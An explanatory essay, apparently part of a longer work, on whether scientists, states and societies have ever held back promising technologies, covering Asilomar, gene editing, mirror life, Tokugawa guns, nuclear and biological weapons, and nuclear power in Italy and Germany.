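Suppose a single group would take twenty years on average to produce an invention. With two groups the average wait is ten years, and losing one group adds ten. With five groups the wait is four years, and losing one adds a year. With twenty groups the wait is one year, and losing one adds about 19 days. That 19-day delay is an average. Nineteen times out of twenty the departure changes nothing, because another group was going to finish first, and one time in twenty it delays the invention by about a year.

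Some groups are better than others. Suppose a field has as much talent as twenty ordinary groups, and one genius of Merton's kind accounts for five groups' worth. If the genius leaves, fifteen groups' worth remains, and the average wait rises from twelve months to sixteen.

Groups don't usually work separately, either. They read each other's papers and hire each other's staff, so a leader who stops publishing also slows the others down. Clancy describes a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger of the First World War, which largely cut off scientists on one side from those on the other. The share of citations going to enemy papers fell by 85 per cent, and the titles of the two sides' papers became less alike with each year of the war. This suggests that discoveries don't simply come when they are due, since the two sides would then have gone on making the same ones. Something similar happened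 to mathematics in the Cold War. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years, and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer, when he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. It is less clear that either side missed many of the most important results.

Once a technology's value is obvious, many groups are likely to be working on it, and a single scientist or small company that refuses to take part will probably delay it by weeks or months. Ten or twenty years earlier, the same field may have had two or three groups and little money, and if one of them had stopped, the result might have come a decade later. People working at that early stage have the weakest grounds for saying that somebody else would do the work if they didn't, and if they succeed, they help attract the other groups that later make that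 claim true.

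## Have scientists ever stopped promising research?

In 1971, only a few laboratories were close to splicing together DNA from different species. If a bacterium copies the result, called recombinant DNA, biologists can grow as much of it as they need. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. When she described the plan at a summer course, her instructor, Robert Pollack, called Berg to object that the altered bacteria might spread to people. Mertz dropped the project. Berg saw no real danger at first, but he suspended the work later that year.

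Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes what Mertz gave up. In 1972 she helped discover a much simpler way to join pieces of DNA, and used it to make molecules that could have made her the first person to clone a gene. When someone at a meeting that August asked whether she had tried them in *E. coli*, she answered that she had sterilised them instead. By March 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had done the first cloning experiment, using her technique on genes from bacteria. Her refusal delayed gene cloning by at most nine months, but it meant the first cloned genes didn't come from a tumour virus.

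### The recombinant DNA pause

Boyer described the experiment at a conference in June 1973, and worried participants asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small group in April 1974. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Fredrickson (1991) reports that Berg recalled his colleague Norton Zinder saying that if they had "any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments.

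Scientists did so in July 1974. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to the journal *Science*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself. They asked colleagues only to think carefully before joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA, and they asked for no limits on other work in the field. They admitted that nobody had demonstrated any harm and that scientists would have to postpone, or possibly abandon, some worthwhile experiments. In *DOOMSDAY*, Time could find no similar attempt at self-policing since 1939, when physicists tried to keep atomic data from Germany.

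Nobody had the power to enforce the pause. It depended on a small field in which the leading researchers knew each other, and several of the people best placed to do the experiments had signed the letter. Roy Curtiss, a bacterial geneticist in Alabama, promised to stop experiments he was already doing. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* both say that everyone observed the pause. But there were no inspectors, so it is safer to say that no violation is known.

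The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. On the last morning Sydney Brenner of Cambridge asked for a show of hands on a statement: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." The great majority agreed. Four or five people opposed the full document that followed. One of them was James Watson, who had signed the original letter but now wanted the work to resume without categorical restrictions. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months.

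Nobody knew much more about the hazards than before. As Fredrickson points out, scientists could get the missing evidence only from the sort of experiments they had stopped doing. But under the letter's terms, the pause could also end once scientists found adequate methods of preventing the new molecules from spreading. At Asilomar, Brenner championed using bacteria and viruses too feeble to survive outside a laboratory. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) then set out precautions that increased with the estimated risk, from wearing a laboratory coat to working behind airlocks. It still called for scientists to defer a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

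A committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules the next day. Full guidelines followed in July 1976. They combined four levels of physical containment with three levels of biological containment. At the second biological level, only about one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory. The NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw its money from anyone who broke the rules, but it had no such power over private companies. It began to relax the rules substantially at the end of 1978, as researchers became less worried about the hazards. In 2004, Berg wrote that scientists had done hundreds of millions of these experiments without any documented harm to public health.

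Some scientists broke the rules that replaced the pause. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned rat insulin genes using a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, because he had confused "approved" with "certified". The laboratory discovered the mistake on 4 February but kept working with the clones for several weeks before destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time found that among the young scientists racing to clone insulin "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

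Genentech, the company Boyer co-founded in 1976, found a legal way round the guidelines. The strictest rules applied to genes taken from living things, so Genentech paid chemists to build an artificial insulin gene. In 1978, bacteria carrying that gene produced insulin. The rules changed how insulin was made, and may even have given Genentech an advantage over competitors who needed scarce high-security laboratories.

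The National Library of Medicine says that none of the federal, state or local bills on recombinant DNA in the 1970s became law. This can't be right about local government, because *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of biotechnology around Boston, finds that local laws multiplied there even as fears receded. University scientists resented the laws, but biotechnology companies and their investors liked knowing what the rules were.

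### What the scientists left out

David Baltimore opened the Asilomar conference by excluding discussion of the genetic engineering of human beings and the military use of gene splicing. Berg had drawn up the final guest list himself. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control research, but decided against it. Signer belonged to a branch of Science for the People, a group of activist scientists. The branch sent the conference an open letter asking for the pause to continue until the public had a say, because it did not believe that molecular biologists could regulate the work wisely on their own.

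The participants also had interests that few people discussed. In November 1974, four months into the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique, although both men had signed the letter. Berg knew about the application and worried that publicity would distract people from the safety question. At Asilomar, Cohen's former collaborator Robert Helling asked him about it, and by Helling's account Cohen refused to discuss it. Cohen later argued that Stanford could use the patent to make companies follow the NIH rules, but Yi sees little sign in the insulin race that anyone regulated the technology effectively.

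Berg replies to his critics that gene therapy and modified crops were still far off, while scientists were already planning the experiments that might make someone ill. This answer is reasonable for crops but less convincing for commerce, since the patent application had already been filed, and for weapons, which *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* describes as one of the most significant and least studied issues at the meeting. Berg also says the participants had a stake in setting the rules themselves. One evening a panel of lawyers warned them about lawsuits and government regulation, and Fredrickson thinks this made them more determined to reach an agreement by the next day.

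The narrow agenda was probably also why the scientists could agree. Molecular biologists could decide in four days which experiments needed an airlock, but they could not have settled the ethics of altering human beings. Berg doubted that a similar conference would work on questions where people have money at stake or hold irreconcilable moral views.

The scientists gave up experiments they wanted to do. The technique worked, competition was fierce, and a few weeks before the letter appeared the *New York Times* had described how bacteria might one day make insulin. Watson came to regret supporting the pause, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. But the pause covered only two kinds of experiment and lasted seven months, and the next meeting was already planned when it began. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can organise a short pause in work they are eager to do,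 but hardly any evidence that they would give up such work for good.

### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

Restraint has lasted much longer in human reproduction, where governments imposed more of it. Reproductive cloning would produce a baby who is a genetic copy of someone else. It became a serious prospect in 1997, when Scottish researchers announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Dozens of countries banned it in people, though the United States never passed a federal ban. A 1998 Council of Europe protocol against human cloning binds only the countries that ratify it, and a 2005 United Nations declaration against it is not binding.

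Nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a person. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement, claimed in 2002 to have done it but never produced any evidence. The science was a large obstacle at first, since Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs. It has since become a smaller one, and Chinese researchers announced cloned monkeys in 2018. Bans on human cloning have been easy to sustain because few people want a cloned child and scientists lose very little by refusing to make one.

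Heritable gene editing has more supporters. It means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the change passes to later generations. It began to look feasible after 2012 with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. In 2015 a group including Berg and Baltimore urged scientists not to try it in patients for the time being. They deliberately invoked their own past, and *Trust in Science*, a paper on the proposed ban, notes that they called Asilomar the "original discussions" of these issues. Under their proposal, researchers could still learn how to edit embryos in the laboratory, as long as nobody started a pregnancy.

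Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed 106 countries in 2020 and found 96 with policies relevant to editing human embryos. Of these, 75 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with exceptions, and none expressly allowed it. No treaty binds every country, and the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention forbids heritable genetic changes only in countries that have ratified it. In the United States, Congress has used its annual spending laws since 2015 to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for clinical trials using such embryos, which blocks the trials for as long as Congress renews the provision.

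He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, broke the restraint. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. Their father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent infection by washing the sperm, so the girls ran the risks of editing for no clear benefit. A third edited child was born later. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China's rules on embryos then carried no criminal penalty of their own, but a 2021 change to the criminal law made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime.

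Scientific restraint can work without preventing every violation, just as a law against burglary works if there would be more burglaries without it. Gene-editing tools are cheap and fertility clinics are common, yet only three gene-edited children are publicly known. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he also wanted to produce gene-edited babies, Russia's health ministry called the plan premature, and he has not announced a pregnancy. He Jiankui's punishment probably deterred some people.

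The rules may not deserve all the credit, for two reasons. Anyone who learned from He's experience would keep quiet about a second attempt, so the lack of announcements is weaker evidence than it seems that nobody has tried again. Also, most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can already test their embryos and choose an unaffected one, so heritable editing would currently help few people whom testing cannot, and nobody has shown that it is safe. Doctors are mainly refusing something that isn't yet useful, which is much easier than refusing a treatment that works.

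Some investors think heritable editing will become useful. In 2025 a San Francisco start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to study it, and Manhattan Genomics, in New York, announced similar plans. Both said that they wanted to prevent inherited disease and would start with safety research. That November, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive had been looking for places where the law allows embryo editing, including the United Arab Emirates. The patchwork of national bans leaves this option open. Three organisations representing researchers and companies in cell and gene therapy had called for a ten-year moratorium that May. A well-funded company that can show its method is safe, and has patients asking for it, would test scientists' restraint more severely than He Jiankui's reckless experiment did.

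### Mirror life

A single violation does limited damage when it harms three children and perhaps their descendants, but it could do far more if it creates an organism that spreads by itself. In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in *Science* against creating such an organism, according to Hunt's CNN report, *Scientists warn of ‘unprecedented’ risks of research into mirror life* (2024).

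Many of the molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth uses one form of each. Its proteins are made of "left-handed" building blocks and its DNA of "right-handed" ones. A mirror cell would use the opposite forms throughout. None exists, but some biologists had hoped to make one. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recalls the enthusiasm in *Regenesis*, by the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis. Because mirror cells would hardly interact with other life, people thought they might provide a safe setting for experiments, or industrial microbes that never caught infections.

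The warning was that this same advantage could make mirror bacteria dangerous. If ordinary organisms cannot recognise a mirror bacterium, their immune systems may not stop it and its natural enemies may not eat it. The scientists who wrote the warning could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. But a mirror bacterium might also struggle, because it would find less to feed on, and British government advisers noted that its reversed structure might make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. Jonathan Jones, a plant scientist who co-wrote the warning, thought the chance of something bad happening was low but that the consequences would be "really awful".

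The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that several of the scientists who warned against mirror organisms had regarded creating them as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds. This makes them more credible than critics with nothing to lose. They recommended that research aimed at creating mirror bacteria should not be allowed, and that funders should not support it, unless compelling evidence emerged that the dangers were not extraordinary. They did not object to individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce and may be useful as longer-lasting drugs.

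So far the restraint has relied on persuasion. The group that issued the warning set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund to continue the discussion, and the fund's deputy director, James Smith, sent a video message to a symposium in Tokyo on how to regulate the work, according to *Mirror life at the crossroads*. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* lists other responses from 2025. Britain's chief scientific adviser chaired an expert meeting in January. The US Congressional Research Service published a briefing, and a UNESCO bioethics committee mentioned the risks in a report. Paris and Manchester hosted workshops or conferences. In September, Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety endorsed the warning's recommendations.

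The warnings continued in 2026. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language summary by the news site kz24.news, says that the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers described the possible consequences as catastrophic. In July the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy to prevent anyone anywhere from creating mirror life. Specialists met in Singapore on 28 September, but none of these steps is a legal ban.

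Nobody can make mirror bacteria yet, so the restraint has not been tested. The warning put them at least a decade away, and Smith has given a range of 10 to 30 years. Making them within a decade would take a coordinated effort comparable in scale and cost to the Human Genome Project, which took more than twelve years to map most of human DNA. A few large funders could therefore hold the work back for a long time by declining to pay for it. Merton's condition, that enough investigators must turn their attention to a problem, is easiest to influence at this stage. No one was waiting for a product, and the scientists who changed their minds gave up only an ambition and perhaps some future grants, whereas Mertz gave up a working technique.

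Stopping so early means deciding with very little evidence. The record of the British meeting includes the remark that "We won't understand many risks associated with mirror life unless it comes into being". Scientists had the same problem in 1975, and solved it by starting with weakened bacteria in secure laboratories and relaxing the rules as they learned more. That approach is hard to defend if a single escape could be irreversible, so researchers have to infer the risks from mirror molecules and ordinary microbes.

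It is also unclear how long the restraint will require only a small sacrifice. Many synthetic biologists want to build an ordinary cell from lifeless molecules, partly to learn how life began. If they succeed, the same methods could in principle produce a mirror cell from mirror molecules. The warning's main recommendation covers only work aimed at mirror bacteria, so research on ordinary synthetic cells can continue. Stopping that too would be a much greater sacrifice. But as that research advances, the remaining steps to a mirror cell will probably need less money and fewer people, and refusals by a few large funders will no longer be enough to prevent one.

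## Have states given up weapons they could have built?

A state that gives up a weapon may lose a war, which is a greater loss than the prize a biologist might lose to a rival by giving up an experiment. So if competition makes any technology inevitable, it should make weapons inevitable.

Governments have abandoned many proposed weapons. Maas notes in the Verfassungsblog essay that Edward Teller's ten-gigaton bomb would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. American engineers also worked on a nuclear-powered cruise missile until the government cancelled it in 1964. But these weapons were of little use. No target required a ten-gigaton bomb, and states with ordinary nuclear warheads did not need weapons that spread radioactive dust. Maas accepts that governments dropped some projects because they looked unworkable, expensive or redundant, though in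 a few cases he finds real concern about risks, treaties or public opinion. Cancelled ideas can also be revived. In October 2025 Russia said that its own nuclear-powered cruise missile had flown 14,000 kilometres. Weapons that armies clearly wanted but states gave up would be better evidence of restraint.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

The most famous example is Japan, which supposedly gave up the gun. Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, told the story in *Giving Up the Gun*. Watt (1979) reviewed the book with interest and some doubt in *A Giant Step Back*. By the traditional account, Portuguese travellers brought the first matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, during a long civil war. By 1575 one army could field 10,000 gunners, though later historians think this figure is probably too high. Some twenty years later, the Japanese landed 40,000 gunners in Korea. Perrin believed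 that Japan by then had more and better guns than any country in Europe.

The Tokugawa shogunate, a military government, ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868. According to Perrin, it made gun-making a monopoly, allowed only a tiny output, and let the gun fade from use. He thought the main reason was that the samurai, who had spent their lives mastering the sword, hated an enemy who could shoot them after brief training. He concluded that people can control a technology even after they have adopted it. Watt was not sure that a long peace in a closed feudal country could prove that.

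Japanese historians make a more basic objection, that Japan never gave up guns. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) summarises their findings from the records of domains, the territories of regional lords. In 1687 the peasants of the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns and its warriors had 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households owned 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. After peasants rebelled in the south-west in 1637, a lord confiscated 324 guns from the few survivors in his territory, but the man who replaced him in 1639 immediately gave them back.

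Peasants wanted guns mainly for hunting and scaring boar and deer away from crops. They largely gave up shooting at people. A 1610 ordinance threatened to wipe out any village whose inhabitants used guns, bows or spears in a quarrel over land or water. Lords and peasants also seem to have had an unspoken agreement not to fire on each other, so protesters who brought guns used them to give signals. Villages helped decide who could have a gun, and one village took away a man's gun because his neighbours thought him selfish.

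Perrin was right that the shogunate restricted production. From 1607 it confined gun-making to approved workshops, and it later paid some gunsmiths a stipend whether or not they made anything, so they would have no reason to sell guns illegally. Sakai, one of the main centres, made 3,883 guns in 1653 but a few hundred a year at most by about 1700. The peak came half a century after Perrin's turning point. The two sharpest falls followed new restrictions, so the rules had some effect, but the long peace had already removed most of the military demand. The country also had a large stock of old guns, commonly estimated at 150,000 to 200,000, though that figure is based on the number of samurai and may be far too low.

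A more defensible version of Perrin's claim is that Japan stopped improving its guns. The Japanese knew about the flintlock, the next step after the matchlock, from 1643, but it remained a curiosity or a diplomatic gift. But Japan sacrificed little by stopping, since it fought no foreign war between the 1590s and the nineteenth century, and no serious civil war after the 1630s. The shogun was also keeping weapons away from his own subjects, as most governments want to do, rather than restraining himself in the face of an armed rival. Even so, some of his subjects cheated. According to MLIT, the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism, the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to learn gun-making and then set up his own works, which produced weapons until the nineteenth century.

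The arrangement ended when foreign rivals appeared. Britain's defeat of China in the First Opium War of 1839–42 alarmed Japanese officials, and some gunners began to study Western methods. American warships arrived in 1853 and demanded that Japan open its ports. In 1855 the shogunate planned to make 10,000 Western-style muskets, and by 1861 its contractors had made 8,000, according to a lecture by the historian Toru Hoya. He also describes an 1865 contest in the Satsuma domain, in which a matchlock expert and his best pupils kept missing a metal plate 200 yards away. The few bullets that hit it barely left a mark. An eleven-year-old boy with an American breech-loading rifle hit the plate with every shot, and his bullets went halfway through it.

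The shogunate could not defend the country without letting the domains rearm, and some of the domains were its enemies. Fuess (2020), in *The Global Weapons Trade and the Meiji Restoration*, describes a demand for foreign arms that overshadowed every other kind of international trade. The Satsuma domain alone bought some 6,600 guns through Nagasaki in 1867 and 1868, and it helped overthrow the shogunate in 1868. Howell (2023), in *Technology, Military Reform, and Warfare in the Tokugawa-Meiji Transition*, argues that the new weapons and the accompanying military reforms hastened the shogunate's collapse.

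So the restrictions lasted as long as Japan's rulers had no serious competitor, and collapsed within about fifteen years of one appearing. This supports the competition claim. But Japan kept its independence despite falling behind for two centuries, because it could buy what it had not invented. The rulers who had imposed the restrictions lost the most, along with the samurai, whose special place in the army ended with conscription in 1873.

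### Countries that did without nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because states gave them up while their rivals were arming. In March 1963, when four countries had tested a nuclear weapon, President John F. Kennedy told reporters that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had them. Nine countries have them today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Kennedy was describing what would happen if efforts to prevent the spread failed, and the low number shows that it was avoidable.

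Maas writes that countries undertook or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, finds that some 31 countries at least explored the idea of a weapons programme, 16 launched one, and ten acquired weapons they could deliver, including South Africa, which later gave its weapons up. About half of the countries that explored the idea went no further, while most of those that launched a programme succeeded. Most nuclear restraint has therefore happened early, before a government had committed much money or prestige. Bleek also lists cases that other scholars would count differently, since the line between exploring and pursuing a weapon is a matter of judgement.

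Lack of ability explains only part of this. The number of countries that could have built nuclear bombs at some time between 1939 and 2012 is, by coincidence, also 31, counting any that could produce the necessary material. Only ten of them did. Civilian nuclear power has also led to weapons less often than many people expected. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* finds that states with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue weapons, and argues that such programmes create political obstacles to it. For example, a country that depends on foreign fuel and reactors has more to lose from sanctions.

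Sweden had both the ability and a reason to build nuclear weapons. It was neutral, with no formal ally, and faced the Soviet Union across the Baltic Sea. Its defence researchers began studying the bomb in 1945, and in the 1950s its military commanders asked for one. The governing Social Democrats were divided. The party's women's organisation campaigned against the bomb, while the prime minister, Tage Erlander, at first leaned towards building it. Around 1960 the party agreed to postpone the decision. Research could continue as long as its official purpose was protection against nuclear attack, which allowed a good deal of work that was also useful for making a weapon.

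The postponement turned out to be decisive, because opponents of the bomb could succeed by delaying the decision until its supporters lost interest, without having to win an argument for renouncing it forever. Public support fell, and the commanders realised that money for the bomb would come out of their budget for aircraft and other conventional forces. By the mid-1960s they had largely stopped asking for it. Sweden signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968. The United States had helped by selling Sweden nuclear fuel on condition that it was for peaceful use. American policy papers from 1960 also envisaged helping Sweden against a Soviet attack, so the country was less isolated than it appeared.

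South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It had six finished bombs when F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989 and ordered their destruction. Workers had taken them apart by mid-1991, when South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. De Klerk did not reveal that the bombs had existed until March 1993, and international inspectors then checked his account.

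The security threat had shrunk by then. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, where they had fought South African forces, and Soviet power was declining. De Klerk also wanted to end his country's isolation as he negotiated the end of apartheid. Critics suspect he had another motive, to keep the bombs from the Black-led government that would soon replace his own. South Africa shows that a state can dismantle a working arsenal, but its government gave up weapons that had lost most of their purpose and that its opponents would otherwise have inherited.

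Alliances probably explain more cases of restraint than any other factor. West Germany and Japan could have built nuclear weapons, but the United States promised to defend them and would have strongly opposed a weapons programme. In the 1970s it also threatened to withdraw its protection from South Korea and Taiwan unless they abandoned their weapons programmes, and both depended on that protection too heavily to refuse. Such pressure doesn't work on a state that has no protector or doesn't trust the one it has. North Korea, for example, built its weapons despite heavy sanctions.

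Cost mattered in Sweden, where the armed forces had other things to buy, but it has rarely been enough to stop a determined government. Pakistan and North Korea, both much poorer than Sweden, have built nuclear weapons.

Norms are the hardest cause to measure. Nearly every country has joined the NPT, but a government that has already decided against nuclear weapons gives up little by signing, so the treaty may get credit for earlier decisions. Some evidence suggests that the treaty does have an effect of its own. In data on weapons programmes from 1968 to 2010, members of the non-proliferation regime were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons when others had recently committed more violations. We would expect this if each government's restraint depends partly on its confidence in the rest, in which case a few violations could undo a good deal of restraint.

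That confidence has weakened. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States, and Russia has since invaded it. In June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites later that month. Iran then suspended its cooperation with inspectors. A government watching these events might decide that a secret nuclear programme is too dangerous to start, or it might conclude that it needs nuclear weapons to deter an attack, since North Korea has them and has not been bombed.

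Allies of the United States also have doubts about American protection. South Korean polls regularly find that around 70 per cent or more of the public want the country to have its own nuclear weapons, and in March 2025 the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that Poland should look at options involving nuclear weapons. In February 2026 the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired. None of this has yet led a tenth state to acquire nuclear weapons. But if alliances are the main reason for restraint, these doubts are more worrying than the weaknesses of the NPT.

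### The ban on biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and confine its research to defence. The 26-year-old programme was among the most advanced in the world. Nixon did not ask the Soviet Union to do the same first. Three months later he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

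Officials had several reasons. Chemical and biological weapons were unpopular, especially after an army nerve-gas test apparently killed thousands of sheep in Utah in 1968. Nixon said publicly that the effects of biological weapons were unpredictable and might be uncontrollable. His speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying privately that the United States would never use germs, and that if anyone used them against it, it would respond with nuclear weapons. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had also argued to officials that biological weapons were potentially cheap, so by developing them the United States would show weaker countries how to threaten it.

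Biological weapons seemed more useful than Teller's bomb, which nobody needed. Military trials in the 1960s had suggested that they could be effective over large areas, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of using them. But the United States had a substitute, and because it was ahead in more expensive weapons, it had an interest in discouraging cheap ones. Nixon's decision is good evidence that a leading power can give up a weapon on its own, but weaker evidence that it would do so if it had no other way to deter an enemy.

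The decision made a treaty easier to reach. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons. It did not provide for inspections, which the Soviet Union had long resisted in arms control. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

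The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s its leaders set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that carried out much of the secret work. Soviet scientists had persuaded them that the new genetics would make better weapons. The organisers of the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering kept that subject off the agenda. At its height the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western intelligence services were suspicious but did not grasp the size of the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

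Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States that year, said that he and his colleagues had been sure the Americans were cheating too. American intelligence may have encouraged this belief. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff argued that a double agent had fed Moscow false reports of a continuing American programme, apparently to make it waste money. If so, the United States undermined the reassurance its own restraint could have given. Without inspections, the Soviet Union had no good way to confirm that Nixon had meant what he said.

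This episode weakens the case for treaties that rely on trust. A signatory ran an enormous illegal programme for more than fifteen years, and outsiders learned its true size only because somebody defected. The episode is more encouraging for a country considering whether to stop first, because the Soviet Union gained very little from two decades of near-monopoly on large-scale biological weapons. It could not openly threaten anyone with them without admitting that it had broken the treaty, and using them in a war would have risked nuclear retaliation. The weapons did not save it from collapse, and their known victims were Soviet citizens.

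The outcome was partly luck. The Soviet programme worked on contagious diseases, including smallpox, and a worse accident than the one at Sverdlovsk could have killed people far beyond the Soviet Union. The two sides also never fought a war in which these weapons might have mattered. The United States could tolerate being cheated because it had kept its nuclear weapons. A country that gave up its only deterrent would take a much greater risk.

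The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspection system. Negotiators spent years designing one, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, partly because it doubted that inspectors would catch cheats. Russia never opened its main military biological sites to foreign inspectors, and the US State Department has said in recent years that it believes Russia still has an offensive programme. Even so, the United States has not resumed making biological weapons.

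## Have societies turned down valuable civilian technologies?

Civilian technologies test whether people will turn down something useful when they face no pressure from an enemy. A country that closes its nuclear power stations may pay more for electricity, and more of its people may die from air pollution, but it does not risk losing a war, as it might if it gave up its weapons.

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, has looked for examples through its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project defines a resisted temptation as a case in which somebody might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology, but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. In 2023, AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger published three case studies, on nuclear power, cooling the planet with reflective particles and infecting volunteers to test vaccines.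 A colleague's summary, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, puts the value at stake at hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars.

### Nuclear power in Italy and Germany

Italy had four nuclear power stations when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986. A year later, between 70 and 80 per cent of voters took the anti-nuclear side on each of three referendum questions, and by 1990 the country had closed all four stations. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Nuclear Power* (2023), a later government put the cost of this decision at over €50 billion. That government wanted to build new reactors, so it had a motive to choose a high figure. In 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident, 94 per cent of voters rejected its plan.

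However, Italy became one of Europe's largest consumers of power from nuclear reactors in neighbouring countries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (2026). It therefore kept some of the benefit of nuclear power without having reactors on its own soil.

Germany gave up more, because it closed plants that were working well. Angela Merkel's government had extended their lives in 2010, but changed course after Fukushima, and the last reactors closed in April 2023. Heninger cites the economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, who estimated that shutting about half of Germany's plants added $1.6 billion a year to the cost of generating electricity, did $1.8 billion a year of climate damage, and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. They put the savings from reduced nuclear waste and accident risk at about $0.2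 billion a year.

Both countries have since reconsidered. On 23 September 2026 the Italian Senate voted 81 to 51 for a law that lets the government write rules for new reactors. The law does not authorise anyone to build one, and Italy still has no permanent store for the waste from its old reactors. In a June poll, about 55 per cent of Italians supported new types of nuclear plant, with the strongest support among people too young to remember Chernobyl.

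In Germany, Chancellor Friedrich Merz said in March 2026 that he regretted the nuclear exit but could not reverse it, according to the Estonian broadcaster ERR's *Merz*. His coalition partners oppose new reactors. The head of RWE, the country's largest energy company, said that no supplier in the world would guarantee a small reactor's completion date at a fixed price. Former plant managers disagreed with Merz and told the government in June that restarting some of the old reactors was technically feasible, according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). By December, Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) treated Germany as the big remaining question in Europe's return to nuclear power.

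Heninger concludes from these cases that technological development is not inevitable. The cases show that voters can keep a technology out of their own country for decades. But France went on getting about 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors, and some 70 reactors are now under construction worldwide, according to industry figures in DonanımHaber's *Almanya Başbakanından nükleer enerji itirafı*. Italy's refusal could succeed without stopping anybody else, because Italian voters were mainly worried about reactors in Italy. It is harder to refuse a technology that could harm people everywhere.

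### Why American reactors became so expensive

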